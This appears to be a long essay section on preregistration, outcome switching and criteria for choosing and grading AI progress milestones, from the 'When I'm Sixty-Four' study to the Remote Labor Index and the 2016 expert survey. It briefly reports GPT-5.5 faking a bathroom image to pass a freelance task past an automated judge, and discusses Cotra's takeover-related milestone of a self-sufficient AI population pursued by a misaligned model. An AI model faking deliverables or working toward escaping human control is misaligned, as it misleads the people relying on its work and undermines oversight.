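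Researchers are free to choose more than the outcome. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments with 20 people per group and no treatment effect, and counted how often a researcher could still find a significant result.

| What the researcher is free to do | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| Nothing: one planned test | 5% |
| Use either of two related measures, or their average | 9.5% |
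| Add 10 people per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
| Take gender into account, or not | 11.7% |
| Run three versions of the experiment and leave one out, or not | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

A researcher who uses all four freedoms is about as likely to report a false finding as one who runs 18 independent tests and reports the best result. Each choice is easy to defend and can be made without any intent to deceive.

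Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn then demonstrated this with real students. Judging by their dates of birth, students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard another song, a statistically significant difference. The short account of the experiment mentions 20 students, two songs and an adjustment for fathers' ages. The researchers had actually tested 34 students, used a third song, asked ten more questions and looked at the results after every ten or so participants. The difference was not significant without the adjustment for fathers' ages.

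This shows how far ordinary choices can go, though not how often researchers go that far. The remedy proposed in 2011 was for authors to disclose every measure, every condition and every excluded participant. It did not work very well. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) checked three journals and found 23 papers that cited their disclosure rules, only four of which claimed to follow all of them. Papers most often cited the rule requiring at least 20 people per group, which the three researchers now considered the least important. By then they had come to advocate preregistration, because readers can check a dated plan but have to take a disclosure on trust.

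### Did results change?

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They included only trials costing more than $500,000 a year, because researchers publish nearly all of those, whatever the result. The share that found a significant benefit on the primary outcome fell from 57% (17 of 30) among trials published before 2000 to 8% (2 of 25) among those published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

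Kaplan and Irvin also looked at the later trials' other outcomes. In 12 of the 25 trials, there was a significant benefit on at least one cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%), which is very close to the old rate.

But other things also changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some of them as explanations. For example, about the same share of trials compared the drug with a placebo in both periods, so a shift away from placebo comparisons does not explain the difference in results. They could not rule out that ordinary care for heart patients had improved, leaving less room for a new drug to help, or that the institute's greater role in designing trials had made a difference. They say that their study cannot show cause.

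According to their tables, funding for 12 of the 25 later trials began before 1997, when no law had yet established the registry, so these researchers probably registered their outcomes after the trial had started. All 12 trials found no benefit on the primary outcome. Registering late may still have kept the researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but the drop is weaker evidence for naming outcomes before a trial starts than it appears from the headline figures.

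Psychology offers a comparison within a single period. In a *registered report*, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data and promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided they follow the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021). The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

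It is hard to believe that psychologists are right 96% of the time. Still, the format may not account for the whole gap, because researchers choose whether to write a registered report and may do so for hypotheses they already doubt. The format also both fixes the analysis in advance and removes the need for a positive result to get published.

A promise to publish the results may matter more than a plan filed in advance. Researchers compared 193 psychology studies that had ordinary preregistration, but no promise of publication, to 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. They did not find a lower share of positive results among the preregistered studies, though those studies did tend to have larger samples. If the same holds for AI, a company's promise to publish a score, whatever it is, is worth more than a filed plan that the company may quietly drop.

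### Plans that nobody checks

A public plan reveals outcome switching only to someone who compares it with the paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They looked for the plan as it stood before each trial began, and treated a change as correct reporting if it was disclosed in the paper. Even so, 58 of the trials had discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new.

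The team sent the journal a correction letter about each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

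The *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the article with the registration and the protocol. The COMPare team needed between one and seven hours per trial to do this. The same journal and *JAMA* said they lacked space for all the planned outcomes, although the average paper in the study included five new outcomes without declaring them as additions. Editors at *Annals* wrote that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship", since plans can turn out to be wrong. That is true, but it is a reason to change a plan openly, which CONSORT already allows.

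COMPare measured how often authors departed from their plans but did not try to establish why. Some departures were probably careless. Goldacre and colleagues cite some evidence from an earlier review, in which eight studies examined whether switching outcomes favoured significant results and found that it did in half of the trials.

Later checks found much the same problem. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019) covers 389 trials that had registered a clear primary outcome in advance, of which 130 (33%) changed at least one. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) finds the same in 76 of 285 gastroenterology and hepatology trials (27%).

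Those figures leave out entries that are too vague to check. The 2019 study excluded 74 trials whose registry entries gave no clear primary outcome, and another 92 that researchers registered only after finishing them. A vague entry protects researchers better than a precise one, because nobody can show that they departed from it. The phrase "operating independently" in Metaculus' question about the Millennium Prize Problems is vague in the same way.

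COMPare also found a trial with three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period. The researchers could have cited whichever set suited the results.

### The objection from weak theory

Some psychologists think that preregistration addresses the wrong problem, even when researchers follow it faithfully. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the match between the statistical model and the theory behind it, and that preregistering the test does not improve this match. An earlier version of the paper gives the example of a random guess about how an experiment will turn out. If the guess comes true, nobody should trust the "theory" behind it, and preregistering the guess would not make that theory more trustworthy.

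The Bayesian Spectacles post *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”* goes through that earlier version sentence by sentence and accepts most of it, including the point that preregistration does not make up for weak theory. It replies that preregistration is meant instead to stop researchers from using the same data both to find a hypothesis and to test it. A strong enough theory could do that too, by permitting only one analysis, but the post questions whether any theory in psychology is that strong. Astrophysicists have far better theories, and they still often hide the key results from the people analysing the data until the analysis is settled.

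The post also concedes that it doesn't matter in itself whether the theory or the data came first. Old data can support a theory, provided that nobody used them to build it. A date stamp is valuable because it makes it easy to prove that nobody did.

Another worry is that a plan will tie researchers to a bad analysis. *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile* (Nosek, Beck and colleagues, 2019) advises researchers to depart from the plan whenever that improves the study, declare every departure, and if possible report the planned and changed analyses side by side. This is good advice, but it depends on researchers being honest about their changes, and COMPare often found that they were not.

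Pre-specification reduces bias, as its defenders argue, but the critics are right that it doesn't establish what a result means. In chess, Fredkin's prize fixed the milestone 17 years before Deep Blue won, yet the milestone was still a poor guide to reasoning in general. A dated plan for an AI milestone would need to state what counts as meeting it, what the result will show about AI, and why.

### Preregistration in machine learning

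Machine learning's own safeguard is to fit models on one part of the data, compare versions on a second, and keep a third, the test set, for a single final measurement. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) argues that this isn't enough, because researchers can still choose the problem after seeing what works.

One of their examples is a model that predicts how often people will share a post on social media. The model is right almost 100% of the time about whether a post will get at least ten shares, mainly because very few posts do. With the same data, it explains only about 35% of the variation in how many shares each post gets. A researcher who tries both measures can publish only the first result without misusing the test set.

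Hofman and colleagues therefore propose a two-part form. Before training any model, researchers write down the question, the outcome, the data, the measure of success and the methods they will compare theirs with. They can then experiment freely. Once they have a final model, but before testing it, they record how they trained it, whether they have already seen the test data, and what they have changed since the first part.

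Six doctoral students tried the preregistration form in 90-minute sessions, predicting depression in teenagers from a survey. Several needed reminders to commit to one plan instead of listing options. One came to prefer another way of filling in missing answers midway through, but kept to the original because of the form. Five of the six saw benefits in preregistration. But when asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three described going back to the test data in ways that could make the final score misleading unless they disclosed doing so. The sessions suggest that even researchers who like preregistration need practice, but with so few students and no comparison group, they can't show whether the form makes published results more accurate.

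In 2020 and 2021, two workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried a stricter format called registered reports, in which reviewers accept papers before researchers run the experiments. Hofman and colleagues point out that this is harder to organise because someone has to find qualified reviewers for every plan, whereas a date stamp needs only a third party willing to provide it. They suggest that researchers could save the form in the project's code repository, which records the date of every change.

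Evaluations of finished AI systems can use preregistration too. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen preregistered two experiments in which judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine and then said which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular human character, and much less often when it wasn't. The preregistration makes it harder to argue that Jones and Bergen shaped the test around their results. It couldn't settle whether a model playing a character should count as passing, or what passing shows about thinking.

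### Where AI milestones differ from trials

A plan's date stamp is stronger evidence of pre-specification for a medical trial than for most AI benchmarks. When researchers register a trial properly, the patients haven't yet been treated, so nobody can have seen the results. But a company can run a benchmark privately in an afternoon, see the score, and file its plan the next morning. To rule that out, the company would have to file the plan before the model exists, or an outside group would have to test the model on tasks the company has never seen.

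A trial also has one sponsor, who controls the plan and is responsible for it. A benchmark score depends on the people who wrote the tasks, the company that trained the model, whoever built the scaffold and whoever ran the test, and none of them can commit the others to a plan. Medical journals can refuse a paper if the trial wasn't registered, though the journals seldom check the details. An AI company can announce a score on its own website without anyone's permission.

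Researchers can decide in advance when a trial will end, but AI progress has no such endpoint, and people check again every time a company releases a model. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated a mild form of this repeated checking, in which a researcher starts with 10 people per group, tests after every addition, and stops at the first significant result or at 50 per group. Chance alone produced a significant result 22% of the time, instead of 5%. Someone who waits for any new model to cross a threshold on a noisy benchmark has the same problem, with no set limit on the number of tests.

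Finally, the measure may not last. Death from any cause means the same thing at the end of a trial as at the start, but a benchmark's owner can correct its tasks, replace it or abandon it. Anyone who promised in January 2026 to report a model's SWE-bench Verified score in December would have seen OpenAI abandon the benchmark in February. They would then have had to choose between keeping a flawed test and picking a new one whose scores were already known. A plan for an AI milestone therefore has to specify which version of the benchmark counts and what will happen if that version is withdrawn.

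## Written criteria for choosing milestones

A trial registry lets readers check whether researchers kept to their primary outcome, but it doesn't help researchers choose one. In medicine the choice is often obvious, because death and stroke matter in themselves. Most AI milestones are watched for what they suggest about something else, such as the future of a profession or the risk of an attack. Several writers have tried to set out in advance what makes a milestone worth watching.

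### Dafoe's six criteria

Allan Dafoe's research agenda *AI Governance* (University of Oxford, 2018) lists six properties that a good target for AI forecasts should have. One is that the target should be relevant, meaning that it indicates an achievement that matters for the economy, security or further technical progress. Dafoe's examples include a capability that threatens the jobs of a large group of people, and AI that is good at hacking or detecting lies.

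The target should also be accurate. By Dafoe's criterion, AI should almost always have reached the target (Y) if the important event is happening or close (E), and almost never otherwise. That means P(Y given E) and P(not Y given not E) should both be close to 1.

This is a demanding condition. Suppose both probabilities are 0.9, and the event has a 10% chance of being near. In 1,000 such situations, the event is near in 100, and AI has reached the target in 90 of those. The event is not near in the other 900, but AI has reached the target in 10% of them, which is also 90. So reaching the target raises the chance that the event is near from 10% to only 50%:

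P(E given Y) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

If AI has not reached the target, the chance of the event falls to 10 in 820, or 1.2%. Such a target is much better for ruling the event out than for warning of it.

| P(Y given E) | P(not Y given not E) | Chance of E if AI reaches the target | Chance of E if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 52% | 0.1% |
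| 0.90 | 0.99 | 91% | 1.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 92% | 0.1% |

For an event this unlikely, reducing false alarms makes a warning much more reliable, but reducing misses barely improves it. Dafoe mentions two sources of inaccuracy. Researchers may reach the target by a method that has little to do with the event, as chess programmers did with tree search. A target may also attract effort simply because it has become a symbol, which is a fair worry about the Riemann hypothesis.

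Forecasters have to estimate these probabilities because nobody can measure them for an event that has never happened. Someone who thinks AI would have a 50% chance of reaching the target even if the event were far off should raise their forecast only from 10% to about 17%.

A target is well specified if judges can settle it without asking afterwards what the question meant. Dafoe cites the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's test of whether a clairvoyant could answer the question without asking for clarification. The target can be a subjective judgement rather than a number if different judges are likely to agree.

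Dafoe also wants the outcome to be uncertain in the near term, ideally with a probability close to 50%. At 50%, learning the outcome provides one bit of information. At 1%, it provides about 0.08 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always the expected "no". Dafoe makes an exception for an unlikely milestone that one forecaster takes seriously, since that forecaster will learn something either way.

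The most obscure criterion on the list is that targets should be "epistemically temporally fractal". A fractal looks similar at every scale, and Dafoe means that success in short-term forecasts should indicate success in long-term ones. For example, predicting next year's fall in the price of computing probably takes much the same understanding as predicting the fall over ten years, whereas guessing which week a company will release a model probably doesn't help with forecasting anything ten years away.

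Finally, the targets should be informative as a set. Suppose AI reaches two targets, each with both probabilities at 0.9, and the chance that the event is near is 50% after the first. If the targets are independent apart from their link to the event, reaching the second raises that chance to 90%. If the second target is a lower score on the same test, reaching the first guaranteed it, and the chance stays at 50%. A long list of conjectures that AI has settled may therefore contain much less evidence than its length suggests.

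### Faulty questions and a council of experts

In 2019, a group of forecasters published a database of 76 questions about AI progress, along with a list of the faults they found in most earlier public questions and many of their own.

| Fault | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A question uses the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) | People understand the term in different ways |
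| Underspecification | A journal article finds that software transcribes speech better than people do | The article may find this for business meetings but not for most other speech |
| Spurious resolution | A government nationalises an AI laboratory | The US nationalises General Motors to rescue car-making, and the company happens to do research on self-driving cars |
| Trivial pathway | The computing power of the largest AI experiment fails to grow 32-fold in some two-year period | The answer depends on how often anyone runs a huge experiment, not on what drives the trend |
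| Badly set parameter | AI can do 100% of jobs | A few odd jobs could delay the answer for years, while 99.999% might come much sooner |
| Bad incentives | The world ends in 2024 | Nobody could collect a reward for being right, so forecasters do best to give the lowest probability allowed |

Trivial pathways are the most serious problem for milestones, because AI may miss one simply for lack of effort, as happened with the video game Angry Birds. The group's clearest example is the board game Othello. Suppose that in 2000 someone predicted that by 2020 a program would play Othello better than any human after learning only from games against itself. By 2020, the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero could very plausibly have done this, but nobody had built the program, so the prediction would have been wrong.

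The group set up a council of AI researchers to rule on such cases. One question in the database was whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021. A published score on a particular set of problems would settle it. The council could also settle it by ruling that a competent laboratory could very likely have built such a system if it had tried, or that a result on another benchmark was equally impressive. The council had to be 95% confident to make either ruling.

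When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a clause like that would have helped anyone with a forecast about it, because a council could have accepted an equivalent score on another test. But the phrase "equally impressive" is vague enough that council members could decide largely by preference. The 95% bar also favours the sceptic, since a council that is 90% sure AI reached the milestone has to rule that it did not.

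The group suggested choosing at random which experts would vote on each case, which makes it harder to pick friendly judges. It also pointed out that forecasters should find it easier to predict the event than the judges' opinions. One problem remained unsolved. The top score on a benchmark tends to overstate progress, because the system's designers may have fitted it to the test instead of the skill.

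### Newman's criteria and the problem of self-pollution

In a 2023 Second Thoughts essay, Steve Newman proposed criteria for milestones to track AI's progress towards real-world impact. He wrote that a milestone should be clearly defined and easy to evaluate, indicate real effects on the economy and society, address the question of interest directly instead of through a proxy, and not allow degenerate solutions. For example, the book by the program Racter was a degenerate solution to the milestone "publish a work of fiction".

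These criteria led Newman to choose paid work and everyday tasks. Besides fixing open-source software, his milestones included completing jobs on freelance websites, working as an executive assistant, writing a good novel, doing the laundry in a stranger's house, and deciding on refunds while talking to an upset customer. Language models in 2023 were easy to trick, so a business that let one issue refunds would show that it trusted the model to resist manipulation.

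Newman then found that many of these milestones are "self-polluting", meaning that AI changes the work used to measure it. Suppose an open-source project has 100 open requests and programmers use a new model to complete the 40 it can handle. If someone repeats the test on the remaining 60, the same model scores zero. A better model that can handle 20 of those 60 scores 33%, which looks worse than the first model's 40%, even though the better model could have handled 60 of the original 100. Freelance work changes in the same way, as clients stop paying freelancers for anything that AI does cheaply.

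Newman concluded that only two of his milestones met every requirement: doing laundry and acing the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. The Putnam is a strange choice because it is an exam with self-contained questions, like the bar exam that Newman rejected as a proxy, and a high score has no direct effect on the economy. He seems to have let clarity outweigh the other criteria without saying so, which is easy to do.

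Later test makers mostly dealt with self-pollution by freezing the work. Newman had considered doing this with software requests but thought it impractical, because the human maintainers who decide whether to accept a change cannot be held constant, and because solutions would leak into training data.

| Newman's idea | Later measure | What the test makers fixed | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
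| Fix requests in open-source projects | SWE-bench | Past requests, with tests in place of maintainers | Faulty tests and leaked answers |
| Complete jobs on freelance websites | Remote Labor Index | 240 finished projects | Freelance work keeps changing |
| Complete a software project that takes a programmer a given number of hours | Time horizon | Tasks timed with skilled people | Long tasks are expensive to time |

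### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the closest anyone has come to Newman's freelance milestone. A team from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI bought finished work from freelancers on Upwork and added a smaller number of projects from elsewhere. Each project has a client's brief, the files needed to do the job, and the work a professional delivered. The projects range from product animations to floor plans, and the median one took the professional 11.5 hours. The team keeps 230 of the 240 projects private to prevent contamination.

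Three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best system, the AI agent Manus, reached 2.5%, or six projects out of 240.

Mazeika and colleagues published the selection rule for the index, which is more than most benchmark makers do. They excluded work that needs physical labour, teamwork or conversation with the client, and work that evaluators can't judge immediately, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out content writing and related categories, reasoning that AI could already do many of these projects and that including them would add little information.

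Dafoe prefers milestones with uncertain outcomes, which supports that last exclusion, because evaluators learn little from seeing AI repeat something it can already do. But the exclusion makes the index a worse sample of remote work, although Mazeika and colleagues call it "highly representative". Suppose that writing makes up 10% of freelance projects, and that AI could do half of those in October 2025. Including writing projects would have raised the automation rate from 2.5% to about 7%. The exclusion also exaggerates later growth in the automation rate, as the question filter did for scores on Humanity's Last Exam.

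That growth has still been fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The projects stayed the same over this period, but the testing conditions changed. In 2025, the default time limit for some agents was one hour. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised their work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Better conditions therefore explain part of the rise, though probably not most of it. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the team had already extended the time limit and added software when it tested Claude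 Opus 4.5, which scored only about 4%.

Mazeika and colleagues report that human evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is weak evidence of reliable judgement when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The team's other checks are more convincing. It audited every pass by hand, and two of its members rechecked 50 projects and found no wrongly failed work. Auditing every pass will take much longer now that there are about 100 rather than six.

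Using AI to do the judging has not worked so far. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on earlier models, where its rates roughly matched those from human evaluators. For GPT-5.5, however, it gave a rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model that was supposed to have produced the picture.

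The Center also tried to express the results as a *time horizon*, the length of the tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. This assumes that AI systems succeed less often on longer tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as human working time rose, so working time is a poor guide to whether AI can do a job, at least outside fields such as programming.

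Freezing the projects stops AI from removing the easy ones, but the collection becomes dated. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting as AI use grows, as Newman expected. The index will still clearly measure how well AI does the freelance work of the early 2020s, but that question will gradually become less important.

Even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could replace a freelancer. Brand and Burnham note that each project comes with a full brief and all the necessary files, and that the client never changes their mind. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI instead gave models its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research, and held them to the same standards as its employees. The leading models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2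 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including those two, and none met the employee standard. These tasks are more realistic than projects with a fixed brief, but they come from a single small organisation.

### Canaries and dependency maps

All these milestones measure what AI can already do. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) instead look for early warnings, like the canaries that miners used to detect bad air. They start with an event that people want to anticipate and work backwards in three steps.

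First, experts list the milestones on the way to the event. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking machine-learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, rather than directly about what general human-level AI would require, because nobody is an expert on that. They also advise asking psychologists which human abilities machines lack. Each limit then becomes a milestone.

Next, the experts draw a map of how the milestones depend on each other. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. Drawing the map forces the experts to state assumptions they usually leave unspoken, for example about whether better memory would lead to better learning.

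Finally, they pick out the canaries, which are milestones that either have many outgoing arrows or are bottlenecks on the only route to something important. Progress on one of these suggests that several other advances may follow quickly.

The first of Cremer and Whittlestone's two illustrations concerns AI that manipulates voters. They propose asking people who run online influence campaigns what limits them, and assume for the example that the answer is that automated accounts converse poorly. Experts would then map the language skills these accounts need, and the canary might be progress in detecting the emotions in a text. Nobody carried out these interviews, so the example shows only how the method would work.

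The second illustration draws on Cremer's interviews with 25 experts from several disciplines about what prevented machine learning from matching an average adult at economically relevant tasks. She and Whittlestone turned the answers into a map and found three candidate canaries: flexible memory, the ability to form abstract representations whose parts can be separated and recombined, and the ability to reason about things not visible in a scene, such as people's intentions.

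They admit that they drew this map by themselves, although the method is supposed to rely on a varied group arguing over it. They also expect later research to add arrows, which can change the set of milestones that count as canaries. A wrong map could direct attention to the wrong area, and a good one could speed up AI by showing researchers what to work on. There may also be very little time between a canary and the event it warns of.

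The three canaries also describe abilities without giving a score that would show when AI has reached them. Cremer and Whittlestone expected abstract representations to underpin grammar and mathematical reasoning. AI systems now write grammatically and prove research-level theorems, so either they reached that canary without anyone announcing it, or the map was wrong to show those abilities depending on it. A dated test for each canary would have helped to tell which. Flexible memory looks like a better choice, because in January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra still listed it among the abilities in which AI agents lag behind people.

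### Cotra's self-sufficient AI population

Cotra, who also publishes yearly predictions and scores them, made that remark in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, while proposing a new milestone. People had been arguing about whether Claude Opus 4.5 already counted as AGI. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and one commentator thought the model met this definition. Cotra disagreed, but found the argument unproductive because the words are so vague.

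Cotra proposed watching instead for a completely self-sufficient AI population: AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair the power grid, and eventually mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from those and build new data centres. She thinks this could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

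Cotra chose AI self-sufficiency as a milestone because it bears directly on her professional interest in whether AI could take over the world. AI systems that killed every human before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. But she warns against waiting for this milestone before taking precautions, because AI could perhaps take control while still relying on people for physical work.

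The milestone depends on how widely people use AI as well as on what AI can do. If companies have capable systems but still employ humans to maintain power stations, AI has not reached the milestone. Under the 2019 group's rules, this might count as a trivial pathway. Cotra defends the milestone by arguing that AI companies and chip makers will race to automate their own production as soon as they can, and says that anyone who expects otherwise has a real disagreement with her about the future. Her defence is reasonable, but a "no" is still harder to interpret because the obstacle could be the technology or the pace of construction.

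This question does fairly well on Tetlock's test, because a clairvoyant could look at a world without people and see whether the machines keep running. Ordinary judges can't run that experiment, and Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining humans are. A council of experts would have to decide whether the milestone had been reached, much as with the Othello program that nobody built.

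In Dafoe's terms, a self-sufficient AI population is closer to the event E than to an indicator Y, and once it exists, it is too late for a warning. It is most useful for generating smaller milestones, such as a chip factory that runs for a month without human workers. Cotra suggests watching for signs that a misaligned model is taking steps towards self-sufficiency.

### Would two careful people choose the same milestones?

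Two careful forecasters who apply all these criteria honestly may still finish with different lists. They will agree on many rejections, such as "AGI by 2030", which is too vague, and "the first novel by an AI", which invites another case like Racter. They will probably also agree that a target is worth less if it only repeats another one.

The benchmarks that Brand and Burnham compared in February 2026 provide some evidence of this. Three teams had all set out to measure whether AI could do real, economically valuable computer work.

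| Benchmark | Main content | Source of the tasks | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Design, video, audio and similar projects | Mostly real freelance jobs | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | Written by professionals and made harder for models | 30% |
| GDPval | Research and writing in 44 occupations | Written by professionals | 74% |

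Each choice is defensible, but a sceptic could cite the first score and an enthusiast could cite the last. This is only a rough test because the teams didn't share a list of criteria. Still, the phrase "economically valuable work" wasn't specific enough to lead them to similar milestones.

Forecasters' beliefs about AI also affect which milestones they find informative. Suppose two forecasters are considering a score of 50% on the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2027. One expects progress to continue, thinks a rise from 41.3% to 50% is almost certain, and prefers to ask about 90%. The other thinks the remaining projects are much harder and is unsure whether the score will reach 50%. Both are following Dafoe's advice to choose targets with a probability near one half. Including both scores is probably the best answer when they disagree only about what will happen.

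Disagreements about what matters are harder to settle in this way. A labour ministry and a cyber-defence agency will disagree about which milestones are relevant without either being wrong. Even within one benchmark, someone has to decide what to count. In the first results from Mazeika and colleagues, Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%), but GPT-5's projects were worth more ($1,180 against $858). The choice between counting projects and counting dollars depends on whether a small client's logo matters as much as a large client's building plans.

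People also differ in how much they mind false alarms. Dafoe wants very few. Cremer and Whittlestone would set a low bar for calling something a canary, because they think it is better to waste some effort on monitoring than to miss a major change. Suppose that preparing for an event that isn't near costs 1 unit, and failing to prepare for one that is near costs L units. If p is the chance that the event is near, preparing is worthwhile when p × L is greater than 1 − p, or equivalently when

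p > 1 / (1 + L)

Preparing is worthwhile once the chance exceeds about 5% if L is 20, or 50% if L is 1. The target in the first example is therefore no use as a warning to either forecaster. The cautious forecaster, whose L is 20, should already have been preparing at 10%. A rise to 50% would still give the other forecaster no reason to start, so that forecaster needs a target with fewer false alarms. The target is more useful if AI has not reached it, because the chance then falls to 1.2% and the cautious forecaster can stop preparing.

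Such differences are legitimate, but a technical-looking list of criteria can easily hide them. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that the people AI will affect could help decide which events to watch for. Whoever makes the choice can also write down the event, its estimated probability, the expected rate of false alarms and the assumed harm from each kind of mistake. Someone with other priorities can then put in different numbers and see whether the milestone is still worth watching.

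## Grading the 32 milestones of the 2016 expert survey

Two years before he published his criteria, Allan Dafoe helped Katja Grace and John Salvatier, of the research group AI Impacts, ask AI researchers when machines would be able to do each of 32 tasks. Enough time has passed to check many of the answers, and other researchers have answered the same questions in two later surveys.

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) replied in May and June 2016. Each person saw four milestones drawn at random, so each milestone had between 24 and 52 forecasters. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of success would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years.

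The milestones ranged from folding laundry as fast as a shop assistant to writing a bestseller. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives their full wording. A task was "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year. Respondents had to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to do it.

### How the team chose the tasks

In a blog post five weeks before the survey opened, Grace (2016) asked readers for concrete tasks that AI could not yet do. She wanted a mix of subfields and of near and distant tasks, and she wanted the tasks to be close to existing AI projects, involve specific hard technical problems, and relate to large changes in the world. Readers' suggestions included writing a bestselling novel, working out the laws of physics from observation, and reading aloud as well as a voice actor. Versions of all three are on the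 final list. The team also interviewed machine-learning researchers while developing the questions.

These aims are too loose to serve as a selection rule, because thousands of tasks would satisfy some of them and nobody could reconstruct the 32 from them. They also conflict. The video game Angry Birds was close to an existing project, but mastering it would not change the world. However, Grace published the aims before anyone had made a forecast, when the outcomes were years away, so nobody could have picked tasks to suit the results.

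The list reflects what researchers were working on in 2016. Eight of the 32 milestones involve games, which were then a favourite test of new methods. The leading laboratories later put most of their effort into language models, which affected how fast AI seemed to move through the list.

### Levermore's verdicts and the Brier score

Patrick Levermore, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, graded the forecasts in March 2023 in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, using only the answers in years. About six and a half years had passed since the survey, but a laboratory might take a year to carry out a task after it became feasible. He therefore compared what the experts had expected to be feasible within five and a half years with what anyone had publicly done by February 2023.

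The experts had expected about 9 of the 32 milestones by then, and Levermore judged that AI had met 10. AI had done better than expected at writing text and code, and worse at games and robotics. It had met two of the eight game milestones, none of the three that need a robot body, and eight of the other 21, so a list with more games would have made AI progress look slower.

A total of 10 against 9 could still hide many errors that cancel out. To measure accuracy on each milestone, Levermore used the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened:

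Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given, and o is 1 if AI met the milestone and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, so lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random between 0% and 100% scores 0.33 on average.

The experts scored 0.19 in the first version of the grading. Two days later, after a reader questioned several verdicts, Levermore reversed two of them in a revised version (2023), and the score became 0.21. He also tested how the experts would have scored if all their dates had been later or earlier.

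| Forecasts | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| All dates 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| All dates 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| As the experts gave them | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| All dates 1.2 times sooner | 0.21 | 0.24 |
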